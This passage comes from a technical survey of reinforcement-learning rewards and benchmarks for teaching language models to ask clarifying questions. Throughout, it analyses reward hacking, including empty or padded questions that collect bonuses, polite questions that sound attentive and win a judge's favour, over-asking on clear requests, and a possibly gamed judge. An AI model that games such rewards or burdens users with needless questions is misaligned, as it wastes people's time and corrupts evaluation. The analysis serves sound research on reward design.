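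If every attempt in a group fails, the cost is the only thing that distinguishes them. Suppose the fourth attempt had also booked the wrong flight. The rewards would be 0, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.10, and the advantages +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO would push the model towards silence, and hardest against the attempt that had asked the right questions. Lowering the cost wouldn't help much, because dividing by the standard deviation scales the differences back up. Early in training this could be common, as groups with identical outcomes were in the *InfoPO* experiments. One way out is to charge only the attempts that succeed, so that a group of failures teaches nothing instead of teaching silence. (This follows from the formula. None of the studies here tested it.)

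*STaR-GATE*, an early attempt to train questions by their results, avoided this trap because it had no cost and no group average. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model everyday requests from simulated users with detailed personalities. GPT-4, which could read the personality, wrote an ideal answer to each request. The training then went in rounds:

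1. The model held ten conversations about each request, with up to three questions in each.
2. The software kept the conversation that made GPT-4's answer most probable, according to the original untrained model.
3. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the questions in that conversation, and on an answer that the model itself wrote after it.

After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. The researchers selected whole conversations for training, so the model also trained on any pointless questions in the winning conversations. It couldn't gain by asking more questions, because the researchers fixed the number in advance.

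In one follow-up test, the original model wrote answers from the trained model's conversations. It won at most 57% of comparisons with answers based on its own conversations, and only 50% after a third round. Better questions alone therefore explain a small part of the 72% win rate, and most of it came from learning to use the replies. In another test, the researchers trained the model on the questions but not the answers. The probability of GPT-4's answer, which training was meant to raise, still rose from round to round, but the win rate fell because the model forgot how to answer and kept asking questions. This is reward hacking in the broad sense, although the method doesn't explicitly reward asking questions.

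### Estimating the effect on later turns

Wu and colleagues deal with weak credit by simulating what happens next. After the model writes a message, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation several times, and the message earns the average score of the results:

reward for a message = E[score of the conversation so far + the message + a simulated continuation]

About half of the continuations end with the right flight booked if the assistant asks for the date and then books, compared with about one in eight if it asks about the colour. The two questions, which GRPO could not distinguish in a single attempt, now earn different rewards. This requires running many extra conversations, so the researchers simulate only the next few turns to limit the computation.

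In one example, the user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply makes several unrequested assumptions and gets the program wrong, while the other asks about the user's preferences. Both score zero if they are judged on the task immediately, because neither contains a correct program. With two or three simulated turns, the question scores much higher.

The score for a conversation has three parts:

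score = success at the task − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + a judge's rating from 0 to 1

The second part is a penalty that grows with the amount the user has to read and write, at a rate set by λ. The penalty is capped at 1, so making a conversation longer after that point doesn't increase it. The third part is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. In the published formula, this rating has the same weight as success, so a question can earn reward by seeming attentive.

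The results partly fit that worry. The table compares the original 8-billion-parameter model, the same model instructed to ask questions, and one of the trained versions.

| | Original | Instructed to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs: pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
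| Engagement rating, average of the three tasks (out of 100) | 37 | 47 | 68 |

Compared with the instruction, training raised task scores by two to four points and the engagement rating by 21. The conversations also became shorter, so the model wasn't simply prolonging them. On a separate set of questions about short passages, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

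In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, those who used the trained model were more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original. This is better evidence than a language model's ratings. But everyone had to talk to the assistant for at least eight turns, so the study couldn't show whether it would have stopped asking questions at the right time. One participant complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

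### Telling the model what a question costs

A single fixed cost suits some users and not others. Someone driving may put up with a question but not with a long list of options, while someone at a desk may prefer the list. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, therefore put the costs into the model's instructions and trained it to adapt. The reward is

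reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the final answer

Accuracy is the F1 score on a scale from 0 to 100. The model can answer directly, ask a question, or give one answer for each possible meaning. Asking is worthwhile if it raises expected accuracy by more than α, the same rule as before.

One example in the model's instructions is the question of what year the first Harry Potter came out in the United States, which could mean the book or the film. Guessing which one is meant gives an expected accuracy of 50% and takes one word, while answering for both takes about 15 words.

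| Costs | Guess | Ask, then answer | Cover both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 10, word 0.1 | 49.9 | 89.9 | 98.5 |
| Question 0.1, word 1 | 49.0 | 98.9 | 85.0 |

When words are cheap, the list wins, and when questions are cheap, the question does. (The second row applies their formula to the same request.)

In training, the model lost 0, 2 or 20 points for each question and 0.1, 0.7 or 5 for each word, and it could ask at most one question. For each request, the software sampled 192 conversations and calculated which sequence of actions, such as asking and then answering, had the highest average reward across the possible meanings. Averaging kept a lucky guess from making a poor strategy look good. The software then fine-tuned the model on the best conversations that followed the chosen sequence.

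The next table gives results on the financial questions that CIGAsk also used, averaged over all costs. The last row shows the result of choosing the best sequence of actions in hindsight.

| | Reward, ambiguous | F1, ambiguous | Asked, ambiguous | Reward, clear | Asked, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told the costs | 11.5 | 55.3 | 18.0% | 42.4 | 4.8% |
| Untrained, always answers | 42.4 | 52.3 | 0% | 56.9 | 0% |
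| Untrained, always asks first | 45.5 | 62.7 | 100% | 46.9 | 100% |
| Trained | 54.3 | 65.7 | 42.9% | 65.7 | 20.6% |
| Trained, best in hindsight | 65.2 | 73.9 | 43.5% | 71.0 | 15.6% |

The trained model earned the most reward of any usable version and gave the most accurate answers. It asked less often as the penalty for asking rose, including at penalties not used in training. The untrained model ignored the penalties on this benchmark, and on another, which used general-knowledge questions, it asked more often as the penalty rose. That model has 9 billion parameters and is now two generations old, so newer ones may handle the penalties better. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when allowed to reason at length, so more reasoning alone doesn't produce a sensible trade-off.

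For the untrained model, always asking raised F1 on ambiguous requests by about 10 points. Under the cost rule, that makes a question worthwhile at a cost of 0 or 2 but not at 20, so the ideal rate of asking is well below 100%. On clear requests, asking lowered F1 by almost 3 points, yet the trained model still asked on a fifth of them. This may be partly because questions had a cost of 0 in a third of the training conversations, where a useless question lost reward only if it made the answer worse.

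The main advantage of this reward over those in earlier sections is that an empty question can't earn anything. But the per-word penalty applies only to the final answer, so a model could write a page-long question for the same fixed penalty as a short one. It could also pack several questions into one, and the limit of one question per conversation strengthens the incentive to do so. Berant and colleagues don't report either behavior.

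### A bonus for asking anything

CIGAsk, Li and colleagues' method for rewarding information gain with a frozen scorer, takes nearly the opposite approach to deciding when to ask. A model that never asks questions can't learn to ask them from an information-gain reward, so CIGAsk adds a bonus at the end of each conversation, based on a label that marks the request as ambiguous or clear.

| Request | Asked at least one question | Asked nothing |
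|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear | −0.30 | 0 |

Suppose the model thinks a request is ambiguous with probability p. Asking earns an average bonus of 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p), or 0.6p − 0.3, and silence earns −0.3p, so asking is better whenever p is above 1/3. If silence on a clear request earned +0.30 instead of zero, the threshold would be 1/2, so the zero tilts the model towards asking. Scaling all the bonuses and penalties equally doesn't change the threshold.

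The values in the table don't depend on what the model asks. "Could you provide more context?" earns the same +0.30 as "Which period are you asking about?" Only the other two parts of the reward, information gain and the F1 of the final answer, are higher for the better question.

Li and colleagues removed the parts one at a time from the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Version | F1 on all requests | F1 where it asked | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear |
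|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without information gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Without the bonus, the model asked questions about 17.1% of ambiguous requests instead of 87.3%. Without information gain, it still asked often, but its answers after asking were worse. The drop in F1 is only a rough measure of question quality, because each version asked about different requests.

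With 3 billion parameters, the contrast was much greater. The model asked about as often with information gain as without it, but its F1 after asking was 0.633 with it and near zero without it (the paper gives no exact number for the latter). We would expect this if the smaller model had learned to collect the bonus with empty questions, but that can't fully explain the result. An empty question should leave the model where it started, and before reinforcement learning the same model scored 0.543 without asking anything. A score near zero suggests that the conversation broke down after the question, perhaps because the model no longer gave a usable answer.

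The bonus also burdens users with extra questions, which F1 doesn't measure. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, the ambiguous requests on which the full method asked a question made up 14% of all requests, and the clear ones made up 22%, so about three in five of the conversations with a question didn't need one. Compared with the version without the bonus, the full method asked on an extra 30% of requests and gained 0.059 in F1. By the cost rule, the bonus is worth having only if the burden of a question on the user is less than about 0.2 on the same scale. The burden is probably below that when the user wants a figure from a company's accounts, but it may not be for a quick factual query.

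F1 was lower with a bonus of 0.1 (0.702) or 0.5 (0.703) than with no bonus (0.736). The model also asked less often with a bonus of 0.5 than with 0.3. These results are hard to explain as a real effect of bonus size, so they may come from chance differences between single training runs.

Some of the model's questions gave the simulated user nothing to respond to. Sometimes the model wrote a question and then a plausible answer to it, without waiting for the user. Other times it restated the request as a statement. These failures were about twice as common without the bonus, possibly because a model that seldom asks gets little feedback on how to ask. The training settings also include a penalty of 0.30 for malformed questions. If that is simply added to the bonus, a malformed question on an ambiguous request nets 0, which is still better than the −0.30 for not asking.

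Li and colleagues also trained CIGAsk on the model that Berant and colleagues had used. It asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones, compared with 42.9% and 20.6% for Berant and colleagues' method. The latter figures are averages over all the costs, including one at which the model was not supposed to ask, so the gap on ambiguous requests is weak evidence of which method recognises ambiguity better. The gap on clear requests is better evidence, since a question is rarely worth asking there at any cost. CIGAsk could learn this from labels, which Berant and colleagues' reward did not use.

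Giving the +0.30 only when the reply makes the correct answer more likely would keep an empty question from earning more than silence, but it wouldn't fix the ambiguity labels, which describe the request and not what the assistant knows. "Book me a flight" is ambiguous, but an assistant that has booked the same Tuesday flight from Oakland for this user every week can reasonably book it again without asking. If a correct booking is worth 1, the bonus would give the assistant 0.70 for booking directly and 1.30 for asking a pointless question first. The rule that deducts 0.05 per question would give it 1 and 0.95, respectively.

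## Judging and testing whether questions were useful

CIGAsk's bonus depends on a label for the request, not on what the model asks. To make the reward reflect the question itself, a developer can use a second language model as a judge to grade each question. The judge doesn't need a correct answer, so it can grade questions about a wedding speech as easily as questions about a flight. But whether a question helps depends on the user's reply and how the assistant uses it, and a judge that sees only the question can only grade how useful it seems.

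### Questions that sound good

Deng and colleagues trained one version of their clarifier on such grades, for comparison with their information-gain reward. They prompted the judge to act as a professional evaluator of question quality, rank the candidate questions from best to worst, and score each from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the conversation so far and the candidate questions, but not the customer's replies to them or the customer's hidden goal.

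Suppose a judge with this prompt compares two questions about the flight, "Which date?" and "I'd love to find the perfect flight for you! Could you share any preferences that matter to you?" The longer question is polite, fluent and apparently relevant, so the judge might score it 8.2 and the short one 8.0. A strict simulator would reveal the date in reply to the short question and nothing in reply to the long one, but the judge's input doesn't include the replies.

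If half the attempts in a group ask one question and half ask the other, GRPO turns scores of 8.2 and 8.0 into advantages of +1 and −1, just as it would with scores of 10 and 0. Slightly but consistently higher scores for politeness can therefore affect training as strongly as a real difference in usefulness.

The table shows how the clarifiers did when paired with the Qwen3-8B agent. Training used shop tasks only.

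| Clarifier | Success, shop | Success, airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's scores | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

Deng and colleagues take the airline result as a sign that judging questions by style or preference misses their value for the task. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With 50 airline tasks, 8.0% is four successes and 14.3% is about seven. If the two figures came from separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, as large as the difference. An untrained 8-billion-parameter clarifier also scored 8.0% on the airline tasks, so a clarifier can do that badly without being trained to score well with a judge.

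The judge-trained clarifier asked more than twice as many questions as the one trained on information gain, but had the same success in the shop. This may be because the judge is instructed to rank questions, which leaves no natural place for asking nothing. Under information gain, asking nothing scores exactly 0.

A student project at Stanford adds minor evidence. A judge scored games of Twenty Questions for either information gain or interactivity, meaning how engaging and coherent the questioner was, and a 1-billion-parameter model learned from the resulting preferences. The model found the object in 11% of 110 games before training, 22% after training on interactivity and 26% after training on information gain. The difference between the two trained versions is only about four games, and both rewards also counted whether the final answer was right.

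### Giving the judge a checklist

A judge that knows what the user left out can assess more than a question's style. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces AskBench, a test based on this idea. A language model takes an ordinary exam question, removes details that determine the answer or makes them vague, and lists those details in a rubric. One original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain. The incomplete version mentions only "a patient" with chest pain, and the rubric includes the age, medical history and sudden onset. In a second kind of task, the user confidently states something false, and the rubric lists the false claims the model must correct.

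The same kind of rubric supplies a training reward. A judge reads each message and decides which items it asks about.

| Message | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives an answer before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing in the rubric | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the items | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of the items | +1.0 |
| Last turn: correct answer | +1.0 |
| Last turn: wrong answer | −1.0 |
| Last turn: still asking | −2.0 |

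A polite question that asks for nothing specific now reduces the reward by 0.8. Zhao and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one on conversations with missing details and the other on conversations with false claims, and tested both copies on 400 conversations of each kind. A question counts as needless if the model asks it after resolving every missing detail or false claim in the conversation.

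| | Untrained | Trained on missing details | Trained on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing details: correct answers | 33.2% | 61.5% | 61.7% |
| Missing details: resolved every item | 21.4% | 67.9% | 80.7% |
| Missing details: asked a needless question | 0.3% | 3.0% | 14.1% |
| False claims: correct answers | 44.3% | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| False claims: resolved every item | 18.8% | 64.1% | 89.4% |
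| False claims: asked a needless question | 0.8% | 21.0% | 46.3% |

Both models improved a lot, but resolving more items did not always lead to better answers. On false claims, the model trained for that task resolved every item far more often than the other trained model, but it gave fewer correct answers and asked needless questions in almost half its conversations.

The published formula would encourage needless questions because it rewards asking about an item even if the user has already supplied it. Suppose the rubric for the flight contains the date and the airport, the model has three turns, and the software adds up the rewards. Asking for both facts, asking for both again and then booking correctly earns 3.0. Asking for the date and then the airport earns 2.6. Asking for both in one message and booking on the second turn makes the shortest conversation and earns the least, either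 2.0 if the software treats the booking as a last turn or −1.0 if it treats it as an early answer. The training code may contain a safeguard that the formula omits, and the 3% rate in the table suggests that the model trained on missing details rarely repeated itself.

The training requests were also all incomplete or misleading, so nothing taught the models when not to ask a question. On a separate set of vague and clear instructions, the untrained model answered every clear one directly, while the two trained models did so for 62.5% and 50%. The published fractions fit a set of only eight clear instructions, so the trained models probably asked needless questions about three and four of them, respectively.

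Some of the other scores look suspiciously high. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the model trained on false claims went from 30.9% to 78.1%, above GPT-4.1's 70.1%. On a medical exam it reached 99.2%, compared with 94.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These questions already included all the necessary information, so better asking can't explain the jump. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the model may have learned to write answers that the judge accepts, since the same judge supplied the rewards and graded the tests.

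Zhao and colleagues compared three judges on 50 conversations about missing details. Any two of them agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 96 to 98% of cases, which makes the gain on that task more credible. They agreed on the intermediate turns in only 60 to 80% of cases, so the reward for questions depends on much noisier judgements than the reward for answers.

### Which missing facts matter

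A rubric treats every item as equally important. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used Shapley attribution to estimate how much each kind of information affects success. This method, from cooperative game theory, adds pieces of information one at a time, records how much each one raises the chance of success, and averages the results over every possible order.

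In the flight example, the date raises the chance of a correct booking by 3/8 if it comes first and by 3/4 if the airport is already known, so its Shapley value is the average, 9/16. The airport adds 1/8 if it comes first and 1/2 if the date is already known, for an average of 5/16. The favourite colour gets 0. The values add up to 7/8, the full rise from 1/8 to certainty. Shapley values therefore include the airport's extra usefulness once the date is known, which scoring each fact alone would miss.

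Vijayvargiya and colleagues applied the method to reports of software bugs. They sorted the information in 500 reports into six categories, such as error messages and software versions, and had GPT-5 rewrite each report with some categories removed. An agent succeeded on 23.7% of 700 of these versions, compared with 43.8% when the reports were complete. They then trained simple models to predict success from the categories present, and computed Shapley values for the models' predictions. The resulting weights, scaled to add up to 1, were 0.34 for error information, 0.18 for implementation details, 0.16 for versions, 0.14 for steps to reproduce the bug, 0.11 for expected behaviour and 0.07 for external references.

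The researchers call this order only indicative, because the confidence intervals overlap. The weights are averages of absolute values, so they measure how strongly a category affects the prediction, but not in which direction. The paper argues that the information people most often leave out isn't the most valuable, but its table and text give conflicting figures. The table lists error information as missing from 65% of the incomplete reports and expected behaviour from 33%, while the text reverses the two. If the table is right, the most valuable category is also the one people leave out most often.

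A valuable question is still useless if the user can't answer it. Someone reporting a bug can share an error message but probably doesn't know in what order the program's internal components ran. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the incomplete one did not. They combined this with the weights in a reward for Clariti, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes a list of questions before a separate agent starts work:

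reward = ¼ (non-redundancy + variety + answerability + relevance)

Each of the first three terms is the share of questions that pass one of the judge's tests, and the last is the average weight of their categories. A list that fails one test badly earns nothing from the later ones. The order matters because a redundant question is easy to answer. For example, if a report says a build fails with exit code 1, a model could earn the answerability reward by asking which exit code the build returns.

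The next table gives results on 250 incomplete reports. GPT-5 played the user, taking its answers from the complete report.

| Who asked | Bugs fixed | Answerability score | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 0.369 | 5.1 |
| Clariti before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 0.382 | 1.5 |
| Clariti without the answerability term | 24.4% | 0.341 | 2.5 |
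| Clariti without the relevance term | 32.0% | 0.390 | 2.2 |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 0.373 | 3.0 |
| Nobody, complete report | 41.6% | – | 0 |

Clariti matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions (its 1.2-point lead amounts to three bugs). The two had almost the same answerability score, so GPT-5 must have obtained more answers, roughly 1.9 per report compared with Clariti's 1.1. Clariti seems to have made up the difference by asking about more valuable things, with 26% of its questions about error information, compared with 10% for GPT-5.

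The answerability score predicts success poorly. Before reinforcement learning, Clariti scored higher on answerability than it did afterward, but the agent fixed far fewer bugs. Removing the answerability term lowered the score by only 0.03 but cut success by 12 points. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this loss to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's context, but a 0.03 drop in the score hardly explains a loss that large.

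This reward has loopholes too. Relevance is an average, so adding a good question can lower it. A list with only a question about the error message scores 0.34, and adding a question about the software version lowers the score to about 0.25, even if the agent needs both answers. The judge's prompt for variety includes only the last two lists it read, so a model might avoid the penalty by rotating among a few stock questions. The weights also describe bug reports in general, so asking for more details about an error message may still earn the highest weight when the message in that particular report is already clear.

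### Tests with a known missing fact

A developer can remove a fact from a solvable problem and check whether the model asks for it, which avoids having to judge the question's quality. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) does this for logic, planning and school mathematics. Each problem lacks exactly one necessary value, and the model picks its question from a list. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must work out how many she has now. The right choice is to ask how many she started with, and the wrong choices are to ask how many she ate or to ask nothing.

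The best models of 2024 and early 2025 chose correctly on more than 80% of the mathematics problems but only 40 to 50% of the logic and planning problems. They often failed to identify the missing information even in problems they could solve once they had it. Choosing from a list is also easier than writing a question. *MIRA-Math* (2026) instead requires the model to ask for the missing value in its own words, precisely enough for a strict answerer to accept the request.

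Newer models score close to the maximum on the mathematics problems, even with several values missing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote harder ones for *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* and added biology, medicine and guessing games, with up to four missing facts in the structured tasks. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did worse as the number of missing facts grew, and often stopped asking too early. On logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling them the right number barely helped them choose what to ask.

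Huang and colleagues' main measure is final sufficiency, which records whether the facts a model has gathered are enough to determine the answer, even if the model then answers wrongly. This matters because models can guess. On an older medical test, a 30-billion-parameter model picked the right answer in 60 to 70% of cases from the incomplete description alone, so its accuracy was a poor measure of how useful its questions were. To counter guessing, they make each possible answer to a problem the correct one in turn. A model that always guesses "penguin" is then wrong when the animal is a shark, a dolphin or a turtle.

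Final sufficiency shows whether a model obtained the facts, and comparing results with and without the reply shows whether the facts helped. Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, made this comparison on trivia questions that require several facts. They deleted one fact, let a model ask one question, and had a second model reply with one fact from a list that contained the deleted fact and about forty others. A third model then answered the trivia question. The score is

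recovery = 100 × (F1 with the reply − F1 without it) / (F1 with the deleted fact − F1 without it)

A reply as good as the deleted fact scores 100, and a useless one scores 0. The table shows results on 400 questions.

| Who asked | Recovery |
|---|---|
| A program that repeats the trivia question | 29.6 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 11.8 |
| The same model after training | 39.1 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2 |
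| One of the researchers | 84.4 |

The program in the first row asks nothing new, yet it scores higher than the untrained Llama model. Toles and colleagues suspect that the answering model favours facts that share words with the question. A low positive score is therefore not evidence of skill, and any test of this kind needs a baseline that asks nothing new. The models date from 2024, so the gap between them and the researcher has probably changed.

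The test also shows that a question can obtain a missing fact without helping. Training kept only questions that drew out the deleted fact. The trained model then drew it out 189 times, compared with 145 for GPT-4o, but improved the final answer only 72 times, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Often the third model already knew the fact or failed even with it. A reward for recovered facts would therefore favor the trained model, even though GPT-4o improved more answers.

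### Decoys, and tests with people

None of these tests directly checks whether a model prefers useful facts to useless ones that sound just as important. Ask2Decide, the test introduced in *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), includes such useless facts as decoys. It contains 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. In one task, the records don't show that a vehicle must be back by 10:00, and the best plan depends on this deadline. The decoy is another vehicle's 10:40 deadline, which doesn't affect the best plan.

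Software that can solve the planning problem computes what each fact is worth. For a hidden fact h, the value is

Δ = min over plans x of max{loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true}

Δ is the loss that can still occur under the safest plan when the planner doesn't know h. If the same plan is best whatever h is, Δ is 0 and asking about h is useless. In a task about blending sweets, for example, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the factory's profit but doesn't change the best recipe, so asking for it doesn't help, even if the price sounds important to a judge.

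A fact's value also depends on what the planner already knows. The 10:00 deadline is worth 0.353 to a planner with only the records and 0.007 to one that knows every other hidden fact. A limit on how long passengers may ride is worth 0 to the first planner and 0.141 to the second. Fixed weights like Clariti's can't reflect such changes within a conversation.

Four current models uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of the decoys, so they hardly distinguished relevant facts from decoys. When facts were missing, 58 to 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5 to 28% when they knew everything from the start. The models could revise rejected plans twice, which corrected many of the failures. Tang and colleagues score a model's questions by its first plan because later plans also reflect what the model learned from the rejection.

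For 22 of the tasks, 19 people who knew the hidden facts answered the model's questions in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, people left out the correcting fact 43% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. The first plan failed less often with people (33%) than with the simulator (49%), but the final plan failed slightly more often (8% against 6%). A simulator can therefore make a model look worse at asking questions and better at recovering from a wrong plan than it would be with people.

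The researchers told participants to answer only questions about a specific object, so the sessions don't show how people would respond to "Any other constraints?" The researchers measured plans but not participants' patience. The user ratings from Saleh and colleagues and from Wu and colleagues are only indirect evidence about patience, because the chatbots in both studies differed in more than their questions. To separate the effect of the number of questions from the effect of their quality, an experiment would have to randomly assign people to assistants that ask either two or six questions, with some assistants in each group asking good questions and others asking poor ones.

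### An audit in six steps

A developer can combine these tests into an audit that starts with recorded conversations and ends with people. To see what each step adds, take two invented assistants that have both finished training on the flight task. One asks six questions:

1. "Could you tell me more?" The user writes 60 words about looking forward to the trip.
2. "What's your favourite colour?" "Teal."
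3. "Is there anything else I should know?" "No, that's all."
4. "Which day do you want to fly?" "Tuesday."
5. "What date suits you for travel?" "Tuesday, as I said."
6. "You'd like a comfortable flight, wouldn't you?" "Yes."

The six-question assistant then guesses the airport and books the right flight half the time. The other assistant asks for the date and the airport and always books correctly. Yet the six-question assistant gets more information, 6 bits compared with 3, because the colour alone carries 4 bits.

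| Test | Six questions | Two questions | Catches | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed facts per question | 0.17 | 1.0 | repetition, small talk | answers the assistant ignores |
| Success with replies, and without | 50%, 12.5% | 100%, 12.5% | questions asked for show | harmless extra questions |
| Information score at equal reply length | 0.05 for "tell me more" | 0.40 for "which airport?" | reward for long replies | short, irrelevant answers |
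| Asks when the request is clear | 80% | 5% | over-asking | an assistant that never asks |
| Success with an impatient simulator | 12.5% | 100% | reliance on one simulator | faults all simulators share |
| Correct bookings among 100 people | 35 | 95 | the burden on users | rare needs |

The first test divides the number of needed facts the assistant learns by the number of questions it asks, counting each fact once and each part of a stacked question separately. If the developer counted every hidden fact instead, the six-question assistant's score would double to 0.33 because the colour would count too. Decoys like those in Ask2Decide show whether the list of needed facts excludes irrelevant ones. The developer should also check how many needed facts the assistant misses, since one that asked only for the date would score a perfect 1.0 and still have to guess the airport.

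The developer replays each conversation without the user's replies and makes the assistant book at once. Both assistants' success rates fall to 1 in 8, the same as guessing, so both had been using the replies. One assistant's six questions had raised its success rate by 37.5 percentage points, or about 6 per question, and the other's two questions had raised its rate by 87.5 points, or about 44 per question. If an assistant's success rate had stayed the same without the replies, that would mean it had asked questions and ignored the answers.

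Removing replies leaves an odd conversation that the assistant may handle badly for other reasons. Swapping in another user's replies avoids this. If "Wednesday" replaces "Tuesday", the booking should move to Wednesday, but if "red" replaces "teal", the booking should stay the same. This shows that the colour question wasn't useful, even when nobody has written a list of needed facts. The developer has to swap both replies that mention Tuesday, because the assistant could otherwise read the date from the one left unchanged.

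Developers who use an information score like *InfoPO*'s should repeat Kong and colleagues' length-matched comparison. Suppose "Could you tell me more?" and "Which airport?" both average 0.40, but the first mostly draws 60-word replies and the second 5-word replies. If the broad question scores only 0.05 among 5-word replies, its average comes mostly from the longer ones. Length matching doesn't expose the colour question, because "Teal" and "Tuesday" are both one-word replies.

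**The test should include requests that need no question.** The developer gives both assistants 100 requests that state the date and the airport. Some requests should also lack details that don't matter. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) separates gaps that make an agent fail from benign ones, where the agent succeeds anyway. Asking about a benign gap is another form of over-asking. An assistant that never asks anything would pass this step, so the result means little without the success rate on incomplete requests.

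**Changing the simulator.** The new simulated user should differ in behaviour as well as in wording. In this example, it answers three questions and then says "Just book it." The six-question assistant doesn't ask for the date until its fourth question, so it has no useful information when it has to book. A second simulator could answer broad questions in full, to check that the two-question assistant doesn't ask for facts it has just been given. Neither simulator would reveal a question that works with every simulated user but not with real ones, such as asking for a booking code that simulated users always have and real users have to look up.

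The developer can test both assistants with people. Suppose 100 people try each one. With the six-question assistant, 30 give up and 35 of the other 70 get the right flight. With the two-question assistant, five give up and the other 95 all get the right flight. The developer should count bookings and time as well as ratings, because the question about a comfortable flight could make the six-question assistant seem considerate and raise its ratings without helping anyone. Even 100 people may include nobody who needs a wheelchair, so the developer would have to recruit such travellers to find out whether two questions are too few for them.
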